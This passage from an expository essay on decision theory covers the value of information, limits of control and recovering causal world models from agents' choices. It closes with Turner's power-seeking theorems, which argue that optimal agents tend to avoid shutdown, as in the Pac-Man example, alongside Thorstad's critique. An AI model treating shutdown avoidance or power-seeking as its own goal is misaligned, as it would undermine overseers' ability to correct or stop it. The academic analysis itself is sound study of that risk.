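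Lastly, the theorem covers only a single agent. Two farmers who don't know whose field will flood may agree to share their harvests. If both find out before agreeing, the one whose field will stay dry has no reason to share, so each is worse off, on average, than if neither had known.

### When one source is better for everyone

The lamp is more valuable than smell in the table above, but that ranking could depend on the cook's utilities. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem. As Kosenko (2021) states the result, every agent that maximises expected utility prefers source A to source B exactly when B is a garbling of A. B is a garbling of A if someone who sees A's signals, but not the state of the world, could reproduce B by adding noise to those signals.

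Smell is a garbling of the lamp in this example. Reversing the lamp's verdict at random one time in five produces a report that is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for both kinds of egg. Anyone with the lamp can therefore imitate someone who relies on smell, in any decision.

A third test never fails a good egg but catches only half of the rotten ones. Neither this test nor the lamp is a garbling of the other. For the omelette, the lamp is worth 0.60 to a cook with a saucer and the third test is worth 0.30. The ranking reverses if the cook is deciding whether to complain to the grocer, which gains him 1 if the egg is rotten and loses him 20 if it is good. An egg that fails the lamp test still has a 31 per cent chance of being good, so he never complains and the lamp is worth nothing. An egg that fails the third test is certainly rotten, so he can complain about half of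 the rotten eggs without risk, and the test is worth 0.1.

In *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem*, Perez-Richet (2017) proves the result by looking at which joint distributions of actions and states the agent can bring about. A better source makes a larger set of them possible. If the agent could achieve some distribution only with the worse source, that source would be more valuable under some utility function. In this version the actions and the prior stay fixed and only the utility function varies. The agent must have at least two actions, because no source is useful to an agent with only one, such as the cook who has only a bowl.

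QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* also describes the theorem in terms of beliefs. A more informative source spreads the agent's possible later beliefs further apart while keeping their average the same. Smell leaves the cook's belief at 0.92 or 0.58, and the lamp leaves it at 0.97 or 0.31.

### Which new actions make information more valuable

Blackwell compared information sources across all decision problems. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, instead asks when changing the decision problem makes every source at least as valuable as before, whatever the agent's prior.

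On a graph of expected utility against the cook's belief p that the egg is good, each action is a straight line. As p rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility of throwing the egg away falls from 7 to 6, that of breaking it into the bowl rises from 0 to 10, and that of breaking it into the saucer rises from 6 to 9. The cook always chooses the action with the highest line at p, so the best expected utility, V(p), is the upper edge of the three lines.

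If an observation will leave the cook at one of two beliefs, a straight line can be drawn between the points on the upper edge above those beliefs. The line's height at his present belief is his expected utility if he looks, and its distance above the edge there is what looking is worth. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, so the joining line never passes below it, which is Good's theorem again. With only the bowl and throwing away, the edge has one deep corner at p = 7/11. The joining line for certainty runs from 7 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1. The saucer's line cuts across the corner and narrows the gap beneath the joining line, so certainty is worth less there. But it also creates two new corners, at 1/4 and 6/7, where small changes in belief now change which action is best.

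Whitmeyer proves that a change makes all information at least as valuable exactly when the new V minus the old V is convex, meaning that the difference, like V itself, only bends upwards. The saucer does not meet this condition, because the difference it makes to V rises to a peak at p = 7/11 and then falls.

When a single action is added, convexity depends only on whether the new action is best for some beliefs and one existing action was previously best for all of those beliefs. Whitmeyer calls such an action "refining". Whether an action is refining depends on which actions the agent already has. The saucer isn't refining if it is added last, because it replaces the bowl for some beliefs and throwing the egg away for others. But if the cook starts with the bowl and the saucer, adding the option to throw the egg away is refining, because it replaces only the saucer, for p below 1/4. It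 raises the value of certainty at p = 0.8 from 0.8 to 1.0.

Whitmeyer's main example is a doctor treating an injured hand, which may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a displaced fracture. She can do nothing or put on a cast. Adding surgery is refining, because it replaces only the cast, and only when she is confident the fracture is displaced. Stretching exercises are a safe compromise that replaces both options in cases where she is unsure which is better. If she is undecided between doing nothing and a cast, and those are her only options, she gains from any evidence, but once she can prescribe exercises, evidence that only slightly changes her mind is worthless.

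Gaining several actions at once makes all information more valuable to an agent if each action would be refining by itself. Removing useful actions can't make all information more valuable unless it removes all of them. For example, removing the saucer makes certainty worth more but smell worth less. Multiplying all utilities by a number above 1 makes all information more valuable, as does facing the same decision repeatedly.

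An agent that values information more in this sense doesn't always buy more of it. Whitmeyer shows that the agent will buy at least as much when there are two possible states, for a broad class of information costs. With three or more states, the doctor may respond to a new treatment by paying for a different scan, which gives her more information about one question and less about another.

Two later papers describe the condition differently. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) proves that one agent values all information more than another exactly when the first agent's problem is equivalent to the other's plus a second decision, with the two utilities added. If the cook also has to decide whether to complain to the grocer, knowing the egg's state is worth 1.0 for the omelette and 0.2 for the complaint, or 1.2 in total. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information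 More Valuable* (2026) uses this to explain why just lengthening a list of options has no consistent effect on the value of information. Refining actions fit the same description. When the cook with a bowl and a saucer gains the option of throwing the egg away, his V rises by the larger of 0 and 1 − 4p, which is what he would gain from a separate optional bet that pays 1 if the egg is rotten and loses 3 if it is good.

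### How much order a bit of sensing can create

None of these results limits how much a given quantity of information can be worth. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found such a limit for a controller that tries to make the state of a system more predictable. They measure unpredictability by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 2 bits for four equally likely states and 0 for a state that is certain. If X is the initial state and C is the controller's action, the mutual information I(X; C) is the average amount by which knowing the action reduces the entropy of the initial state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved that

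entropy removed with sensing ≤ most entropy removable without sensing + I(X; C)

Suppose a controller can flip either bit, both or neither in a two-bit system whose four states are equally likely. If it can't observe the bits, it only rearranges the states, so it removes no entropy.

| Controller | I(X; C) in bits | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0 | 0 |
| Sees the first bit, flips it if it is 1 | 1 | 1 |
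| Does the same with a 90 per cent reliable sensor | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sees both bits, flips each one that is 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sees the first bit, flips the second if the first is 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last controller gathers one bit of information but gains nothing from it. If we add an action that resets both bits to 0, a blind controller can remove all 2 bits of entropy, so sensing becomes worthless. The saucer similarly made looking at the egg less valuable.

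The proof treats a controller that senses as a collection of blind ones. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), give it in these steps:

1. Consider only the occasions when the controller takes a particular action c. On those occasions the initial state has entropy H(X | c), and the controller does just what a blind controller that always took c would do. It can't remove more entropy than the best blind controller could.
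2. Average over actions. The final entropy, for someone who knows the action, is at least H(X | C) minus the most that a blind controller can remove.
3. For someone who doesn't know the action, the final entropy is at least as high. Subtracting it from H(X) gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information.

In step 1 the blind controller starts from whatever distribution goes with action c, so the blind term has to be a maximum over all starting distributions. For example, suppose each action names one of the four states. Naming the current state sends the system to 00, and naming any other sends it at random to 01, 10 or 11. The system starts in 01 or 10 with equal probability. A controller that sees which it is can always reach 00, removing 1 bit of entropy. A blind controller with the same start does best by naming 00 or 11, which leaves three equally likely states and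 raises the entropy to 1.58 bits. One bit of sensing has therefore improved the result by 1.58 bits. The bound still holds, because a blind controller that starts from a known state can keep the entropy at zero, so the blind term is 0 and not −0.58. But when two controllers have the same start, a bit of sensing can add more than one bit of order, contrary to the popular summary of the bound. The 2004 paper also defines a controller's efficiency as its improvement over blind control divided by the information it gathers, with 1 as the optimum, and the sensing controller here would score 1.58.

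Touchette and Lloyd apply the bound to controllers that measure an error and subtract it. Suppose the error has variance 1 and the measurement adds independent noise, also with variance 1, both normally distributed. The measurement then supplies half a bit. If the controller subtracts the full measured value, the remaining error is all noise, again with variance 1, so no uncertainty has been removed. Subtracting half the measured value leaves a variance of 1/2 and removes half a bit, the most the bound allows. The formula for shrinking noisy estimates gives the right fraction. In chaotic systems the blind term is negative, since small uncertainties grow by themselves. If they grow by λ bits per step under the available action that amplifies them least, the controller must sense at least λ bits per step to keep them from growing.

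### From entropy to utility

Entropy measures how concentrated the outcomes are, not which outcomes they are. A controller that always produces 11 scores as well as one that always produces 00, even if 11 is a disaster. If the system is in 11 with probability 0.9, flipping both bits may be extremely valuable, yet it leaves the entropy unchanged. If the cook were judged by the entropy of the number of eggs in the omelette, his best policy would be to throw the sixth egg away every time, because he would then always get five. The informed cook does better by his own preferences with an outcome that varies. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires more than limiting entropy, but that the ability to limit it is a prerequisite. Some goals don't require even that ability, such as playing rock, paper, scissors unpredictably.

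*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* treats a related problem, for a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment, but the aim is again to minimise the entropy of an output. Simply replacing entropy with utility in the Touchette–Lloyd bound doesn't work. If 00 has utility 1 and the other states have utility 0, a blind controller that starts in 11 can flip both bits and raise utility by 1, the largest gain possible. Because the blind term is a maximum over all starts, it already covers any gain a controller could make, so the inequality doesn't limit what sensing adds.

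A limit for a fixed start does follow from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Compare the controller with a blind one that takes each action equally often but at random. If utilities span a range R, sensing can raise expected utility by at most about

R · √(0.35 · I(X; C))

Because of the square root, small amounts of information can be worth a great deal per bit. A sensor that identifies the result of a coin toss 55.9 per cent of the time supplies 0.01 bits. It raises an agent's chance of guessing the toss by 5.9 percentage points, and the remaining 0.99 bits can add at most another 44.1 points.

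If the measure of success has no fixed range, there is no such limit, and the value of information can depend heavily on the size of the action set. Suppose an agent can send any million-bit message, but the message gets through only with the right 50-bit password. A guess succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so knowing the password raises the average amount transmitted per attempt from about a billionth of a bit to a million bits. If the agent could send only one-bit messages, the same 50 bits of knowledge would be worth at most one bit per attempt.

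## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

We have asked how much utility an agent's world model brings. We can also ask whether an agent that does well in many different situations must have a world model. A thermostat keeps a room warm without one. But Levine points out that if someone connects its output to an air conditioner, it will respond to a falling temperature by making the room even colder. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would seem to need some knowledge of cause and effect.

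In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed the need for a world model. He argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Some later programs handle a wide range of tasks even though nobody built a world model into them.

### An agent that adapts to interventions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that achieving low regret under a range of interventions requires a causal model. Their agent makes a single decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on environment variables that influence one another. An observer knows the utility function and can make local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it, shifting it or swapping true and false. The observer can also hide some of the agent's observations,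 or mix interventions by choosing among them at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force, and its regret never exceeds δ.

Suppose an agent is choosing between shoes and boots for a walk along a path beside a sprinkler. Boots always have utility 6, while shoes have utility 10 on a dry path and 0 on a wet one. The sprinkler is on 30 per cent of the time. The path is wet 80 per cent of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10 per cent when it is off, so it is wet 31 per cent of the time overall. If nobody intervenes, the agent should wear shoes, which have an expected utility of 6.9.

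If someone turns the sprinkler on, the agent should wear boots, because the expected utility of shoes falls to 2. The agent can't work this out just from how often the sprinkler is on and the path is wet, because the same frequencies would fit a world where the sprinkler waters only a flower bed and a faulty sensor tends to turn it on when the path is wet. In that world, the path would be wet only 31 per cent of the time when someone turned the sprinkler on by hand. An agent that wrongly believed it was in that world would keep its shoes on and lose 4 units of expected utility.

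Richens and Everitt prove three theorems:

- If the agent is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility.
- If its regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small.
- In the other direction, a causal model with small errors is enough to find policies with small regret, for any utility function over the same variables.

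The third theorem means that a model recovered from one agent can serve other purposes. Someone who has worked out how the sprinkler affects the path could use that knowledge to decide whether to leave a parcel there.

The first two theorems hold only for "almost all" environments, because a variable can affect the environment without affecting the agent's choice. For example, a variable might increase the spread of a payoff without changing its average. An agent that maximises expected payoff would ignore this change, so its choices couldn't reveal the variable's effect.

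### Finding where the choice switches

The proof is a method for extracting the model. Suppose the observer wants to find m, the probability that the path is wet after someone turns the sprinkler on. The agent wears boots when the observer turns the sprinkler on, and shoes when the observer dries the path. The observer now does the first with probability q and the second otherwise. The path is then wet with probability q · m, so the agent is indifferent between shoes and boots when

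10 · (1 − q · m) = 6

or q · m = 0.4. If the agent switches from shoes to boots at q = 0.5, the observer can conclude that m is 0.8.

The observer can repeat this with other interventions:

| Intervention, with probability q | Otherwise | Switch at q | Chance of a wet path under the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn the sprinkler on | dry the path | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| turn the sprinkler off | soak the path | 0.67 | 0.10 |
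| do nothing | soak the path | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The first two rows differ, so the sprinkler affects the path. Causal graphs have no loops, so the path can't also affect the sprinkler. The third row then gives how often the sprinkler is normally on, (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.3. The observer has now recovered the whole model from the agent's choice of footwear. In larger graphs, the method starts with the variables that affect utility directly and works back to their causes.

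An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. If its regret can be as high as 0.4, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55 in the first row, and the observer's estimate of m could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. With a limit of 0.04, the range narrows to 0.79 to 0.81. This error can hide weak causal effects. If the sprinkler raised the chance of a wet path only from 0.10 to 0.12, the choices of an agent with regret up to 0.4 might never show that the sprinkler had any effect. An agent allowed a regret of 4 could wear boots every time, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices.

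The observer also has to know which variable is the decision and what the agent wants. A switch at q = 0.5 would equally fit m = 0.4 if boots were worth 8. Levine notes that without further assumptions we can't recover both a goal and a model from behavior, because many pairs fit the same behavior. In this example, one more experiment would be enough. If the observer soaks the path with a known probability and dries it otherwise, the agent will switch to boots at a probability of 0.4 if they are worth 6 and 0.2 if they are worth 8. This experiment measures utility using gambles with known probabilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

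Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables. They recovered models from simulated agents with different limits on regret, and compared the errors in the graph and joint probabilities with those of random guesses. They report that the method can learn the underlying model. But two variables allow only three graphs (an arrow in either direction, or none), so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a large problem. The method also assumes exact access to the agent's policy. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each one gave only a single action sampled from the policy.

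### The effects of the agent's own acts

Richens and Everitt assume that every decision they study can affect utility directly, but not any environment variable that utility depends on. In the example, wearing boots does not make the path wet. The assumption covers tasks such as classifying images, where the answer doesn't change the picture, but excludes chess, where each move changes the position. The theorems therefore concern causal relations among the environment variables, and they don't show that the agent must know the effects of its own acts. In the boots example, the observer knew from the start what boots and shoes were worth on each kind of path.

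The theorems don't apply to the kidney-stone case if success is an environment variable, because the treatment affects whether the operation succeeds. We could instead make the success rates for each treatment and stone size part of the utility function. But the observer would then have to know these rates already, and they are what the doctor most needs to learn. The agent's choices wouldn't even reveal how common small stones are, because treatment A has the higher success rate for both sizes and the agent would always choose it. Richens and Everitt exclude problems like this by assuming that the best decision depends on the probabilities of the environment variables.

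They expect their results to extend to decisions that affect the environment, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove this.

It is also debatable how surprising the theorems are. An agent that responds well to every local intervention already behaves as if it knew what each intervention does, so we may have assumed most of the conclusion. In a later paper, Richens, Everitt and two colleagues make a similar objection to some research on neural networks. They argue that assuming an agent responds well to interventions amounts to assuming it has a causal model. In defence of the theorems, the observer can recover relations between variables that the agent may never see, using only the agent's preferences between actions and no stated probabilities.

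The condition is also very demanding, because it covers interventions on all the environment variables. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to reveal a less complete model. Accurate prediction under normal conditions requires even less. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes accurately, although other researchers found that it had not improved understanding of the underlying biochemical processes.

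### Goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The observer wants to recover these transition probabilities.

The observer gives the agent different goals instead of intervening on the environment. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and then another on the next step, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. For example, if the best policy would succeed 60 per cent of the time, an agent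 with δ = 0.9 must succeed at least 6 per cent of the time.

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An observer asks it to push the door ten times and gives it two ways to succeed. It can press a green button first, and succeed if the door opens at most r times, or press a red button first, and succeed if the door opens more than r times. Its choice of button is therefore a bet on whether the door will open more than r times.

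With r = 6, the door has a 65 per cent chance of opening more than six times, so the robot should press red. With r = 7, it has a 62 per cent chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot should press green. If the observer sees an optimal robot switch from red to green between these two values, the door's probability of opening must lie between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, a switch at r = 70 would narrow that range to between 0.694 and 0.704.

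For an agent that chooses without randomising, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

We can derive this bound from the door example:

1. Each push uses two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the result. The button uses one more, so a goal of depth n allows N = (n − 1)/2 pushes.
2. An agent with failure rate δ may bet on the less likely result, but only if its probability is at least 1 − δ times that of the other. The less likely result must therefore have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).
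3. By Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far to one side of an average, the switch must be within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the expected number of openings.
4. That standard deviation is √(N · P(1 − P)). Dividing by N to get an error in P, and replacing N with (n − 1)/2, gives the bound.

With P = 0.5 and n = 101, or 50 pushes, the error is at most 0.07 for δ = 0 and 0.22 for δ = 0.9. The bound is loose for an optimal agent, whose switch would place P between about 0.49 and 0.51. For δ = 0.9, an error of 0.22 allows estimates from 0.28 to 0.72, which is too imprecise to make a useful model. Longer goals lower the bound for any δ below 1. For δ = 0.9, it falls to 0.022 at n = 10,001.

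The agent doesn't need to know much about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the error bound at n = 101 and δ = 0 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent could treat such a transition as impossible and still choose optimally in all the 50-push bets.

The proof also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can keep trying the same action. The theorem therefore doesn't cover decisions with irreversible actions, such as the cook's decision whether to break the sixth egg.

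### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem gives no useful bound for agents that pursue only goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could derive one from such an agent's choices. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal that it must achieve immediately after its first action, its choices place no limits on any single transition probability.

To choose well for an immediate goal, an agent needs to know at most which action is most likely to reach it, not how likely that action is to succeed. Its choices therefore may not reveal transition probabilities. For example, if all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the agent's behavior is consistent with a given transition having any probability from 0 to 1.

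The choice between shoes and boots is also a single step, but it reveals probabilities because the observer can vary q and knows the utilities. The cook's choice of a saucer likewise shows that he thinks the egg is good with a probability between 1/4 and 6/7. An immediate goal that the agent either reaches or misses gives the observer no known quantity to compare the probability with. In the goals with many steps, the observer can compare it with the number of successes.

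### Testing the method on imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behavior, using longer records to make the agents more capable. They measured capability by the greatest depth at which the average failure rate was at most 4 per cent.

Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in the theorem. This suggests that the method can tolerate some complete failures if the agent usually does well.

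An environment of this size has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, many of them zero here. With 50 attempts per goal, the observer can find each switch in six questions by halving the remaining range each time, or 12,000 questions in total. A computer can easily ask that many, but the number grows with the square of the number of states. A million states would require about 30 trillion questions, and an agent that did well at the goals would be hard to find.

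### Random choices and hidden states

The bound for δ = 0.9 depends on the agent not randomising. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the green and red buttons, and then pushes the door as asked, wins at least half as often as the best policy, so its failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5. But we can learn nothing about the door from its choices.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as their failure rate is below 1/2. The observer looks for the point where the agent becomes more likely to press one button than the other. For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the bound on the error is about 0.11 for δ = 0 and 0.18 for δ = 0.4. So the claim that even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model holds only for agents that choose deterministically.

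Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The bet on 50 pushes, written as a list of acceptable sequences, has 2⁵⁰ entries, about a million billion. Each of his goals offers only two sequences, such as one success or several failures in a row. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.3. An optimal agent will choose three failures in a row (probability 0.34) over one success, but one success over four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices show that the probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

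Finally, Cifuentes extends the theorem to environments where the agent can't see the whole state, a case that Richens and colleagues left open. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. In the proof, the agent needs its knowledge only for its first action, when it decides which result to bet on. It then moves at random until it has made all the required attempts.

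In such an environment, an agent might be unable to learn the probabilities it needs. The theorem shows what a successful agent would have to know, but not that such an agent is possible. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. An agent that always sees the same thing can then be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

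### New goals and new environments

An agent needs different knowledge to adapt to new goals than to adapt to new environments. Suppose the state at each moment consists of whether the sprinkler is on and whether the path is wet. An agent that knows how likely each combination is after each action can plan for any goal about the sprinkler and the path. If the sprinkler wets the path within a single time step, the agent needn't know which one affects the other, because causation in either direction is consistent with almost any set of transition probabilities. It needs to know the direction only if someone interferes, for example by soaking the path by hand.

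From a similar example, Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. But transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge. When the agent sees the full state, no hidden confounder can affect both its action and the next state, so P(s′ | s, a) is the effect of setting the action. The theorem about goals therefore covers the effects of the agent's own acts, which the shoes-and-boots example left out. Richens and colleagues leave open how much other causal knowledge such an agent must have.

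### Does the agent use the model?

Both theorems show that we can calculate a model from the agent's policy, but not that the agent consults a model when it acts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, and Levine makes the same point about the earlier theorem. An agent could in principle be an enormous table listing an action for every goal and history, with no planning. For the door goals, we could shorten this table to a list of the values of r at which the agent switches. But dividing each of these values by the number of pushes gives an approximate transition probability, so the shortened table would be a crude list of transition probabilities. Whether we call that a world model is partly a matter of definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term ambiguous and notes that we can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model.

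To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. In a 2022 study that Richens and Everitt discuss, Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, including for boards outside the training data. This is evidence that the language model uses the representation, but representing the state of the board is different from modeling how the board changes.

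Each approach can miss something the other finds. Richens and colleagues need only the agent's choices, so they can study an agent whose internal workings are secret. But an agent with an accurate model may plan badly, and its choices could then make the model seem less accurate than it is.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. As Richens and colleagues explain, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises entropy must follow a deterministic policy. That policy can be the same action in every state, as with the blind controller that always resets both bits to 0, so the theorem doesn't prove that every good controller must have a model of what it controls, though it is often cited as proof. The newer theorems give a stronger conclusion because they require the agent to succeed under many interventions or goals, which a single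 fixed response can't do.

The probabilities in Savage's theorem are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Richens and colleagues can recover the true probabilities because they assume the agent succeeds in the real environment. If they instead assume the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Their method requires only the action the agent chooses for each goal, whereas Savage's theorem requires the agent's ranking of all acts.

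### Causal reasoning in language models

Richens and Everitt cite work from 2023 in which language models achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on causal reasoning benchmarks, but they note that researchers disagree about whether this is genuine causal reasoning. *Causal Parrots*, another paper from that year, argued that language models may talk about causality without being causal. Both 2023 papers tested older models, so their results may not apply to current ones.

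The conditions of both theorems concern how well an agent acts, so a high score on these questions doesn't meet them. A model that has read that sprinklers make paths wet might answer correctly but still recommend shoes after someone turns the sprinkler on.

We could test for this by giving a language model the choice between shoes and boots for many values of q, without telling it how often the sprinkler makes the path wet. If it switches at q = 0.50 when the sprinkler is on and q = 0.67 when it is off, and believes that the sprinkler is normally on 30 per cent of the time, it should switch at about q = 0.87 when nobody touches the sprinkler. Switching points that fit together in this way would be evidence that one causal model accounts for its choices. We would have to compare the recovered probabilities with how often the path actually gets wet to find out whether that causal model is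 accurate.

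## When the set of actions is not fixed in advance

To recover a world model from an agent's choices, an observer has to know what else the agent could have chosen. The standard model takes the action set A as given, but an agent's first action often determines what it can do next. For example, once the cook has broken the egg into the bowl, he can no longer throw it away.

### Keeping options open

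Suppose an agent comes to a fork in a path. The left path leads to one house, and the right path leads to a square with three houses. The agent will live in whichever house it picks. We don't know its utilities, so we treat them as four independent draws from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero and each house is equally likely to be the best, so the best house is on the right with probability 3/4. In general, if one action leads to a choice among m outcomes and another to a choice among k different outcomes, the first action is optimal with probability

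m / (m + k)

This doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on the agent being a maximiser. An agent that wants the worst house, or picks one of the four at random, also goes right three times in four.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Their main theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so only the states where they end up matter. The theorem needs no assumption about how rewards are distributed. Instead, it considers any reward function together with all its permutations, which are the different ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. If the four houses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 permutations, and going right is best in the 18 that put the 4 on the right.

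The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the end states on the right include a copy of those on the left. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, we can exchange the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies, and going right becomes strictly better. Every permutation that favours left can therefore be paired with one that favours right, so going left can't be better in more permutations than going right. This result is weaker than m/(m + k), but it also covers environments with randomness and agents that end up cycling through states.

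Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other end states within reach. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward should therefore avoid the ghost. This follows only if the agent cares about the distant future. An agent that cares only about its next state is equally likely to prefer either path, because each leads to just one next state.

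Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average utility an optimal agent could attain from it, across the utility functions the agent might have. If each village's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state has power 1/2 when the agent can reach one village from it and 3/4 when it can reach three. The action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Suppose a north road leads to a village where the agent can settle or travel on to two others, and a north-east road leads straight to those two. Going north leads to more power (3/4) than going north-east (2/3) because it keeps all three villages within reach. But going north is a detour unless the first village is the best of the three, so it is optimal with probability 1/3. Their paper gives an example with the same figures.

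Power also depends on what the agent knows. In another of their examples, one room has two exits that are easy to find. A second room has three exits, but two of them open only if the agent takes one particular action out of 10^(10^10). With uniform utilities, the first room is worth 2/3. The second is worth 1/2 to an agent that has found only the easy exit and 3/4 to one that knows all three, so the agent should enter the second room only if it knows how to open the other two exits.

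### Whose goals are these?

Designers choose an AI system's goals deliberately, not by shuffling rewards. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this the problem of designer neutrality. If shutdown is one of 1,000 end states and their utilities are independent draws, it is the best state with probability 1/1000. A designer who wants the system to accept shutdown can make that probability much higher. Choosing the right reward function may be hard, but Thorstad says that claim needs a separate argument. Turner and colleagues agree that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

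Thorstad also objects that an agent can find something useful and still refuse to do some things to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorem counts the reward functions for which an option is best, which doesn't show how much harm an agent would accept to keep that option.

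Turner has since changed his view of what the result depends on. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), he and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent is optimal and require only that changing some parameter can redirect its choice. Their simplest example is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6, picks A if the number is 1, and otherwise picks B. Replacing 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice from A to B, so most numbers give B. If a rule picks A whatever the number is, we can't predict its choice by counting options.

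On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner had already called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the kind of AI that people want. He later wrote that he had mistakenly treated reward in his first paper as what a trained agent tries to get. Reward shapes a system's behavior during training, but the trained system may pursue something else. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose actions for their consequences.

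The probability m/(m + k) also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If the house on the left has ten rooms and the agent cares which one it gets, there are ten outcomes on the left and three on the right. Going left is now optimal with probability 10/13, although the paths haven't changed.

### Acts or decisions

It can also be unclear which actions belong in the rows of a decision table. *What are our options? (again)* quotes an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a hiker called Jane comes to a fast-flowing creek. She could ford it, look for an easier crossing upstream or turn back. She is able to ford it but seriously doubts that she can.

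Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions instead of ordinary physical acts. Suppose Jane is at a creek, and fording it is worth 10 to her, going upstream 7, turning back 3, and failing halfway across 0. If her options are the acts she is able to perform, fording is best, with a utility of 10. If her options are decisions, and she gives herself a 60 per cent chance of getting across, deciding to ford has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she should go upstream. Hedden also suggests that she shouldn't ford the creek.

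*What are our options? (again)* objects that Hedden wrongly attributes to Jeffrey and Lewis the view he refutes. Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent can make true "if he pleases", and Lewis likewise required that the agent be able to act on an option at will. Someone who doesn't know whether she can cross a creek arguably can't cross it at will, so Jeffrey's and Lewis's definitions may already exclude crossing it from her options.

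Treating options as decisions has its own difficulty. Hedden wants an agent's options to depend only on her state of mind, so that she can always know what they are. But suppose a neuroscientist would secretly stop Jane from deciding to turn back if she were about to. Her state of mind is the same as it would be without the neuroscientist, but she can't decide to turn back. If her options must be things she can really do and must depend only on her state of mind, then deciding to turn back can't be an option even when there is no neuroscientist. The same argument applies to each of her other decisions, so she would have no options.

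Whether we list acts or decisions affects where we record an improvement in capability. Suppose Jane becomes more capable by practising until she can get across nine times in ten. If we list only acts she can reliably perform, her action set A gains an action. If we list decisions, A stays the same, but deciding to ford now has an expected utility of 9.

### Tables of choices and environments

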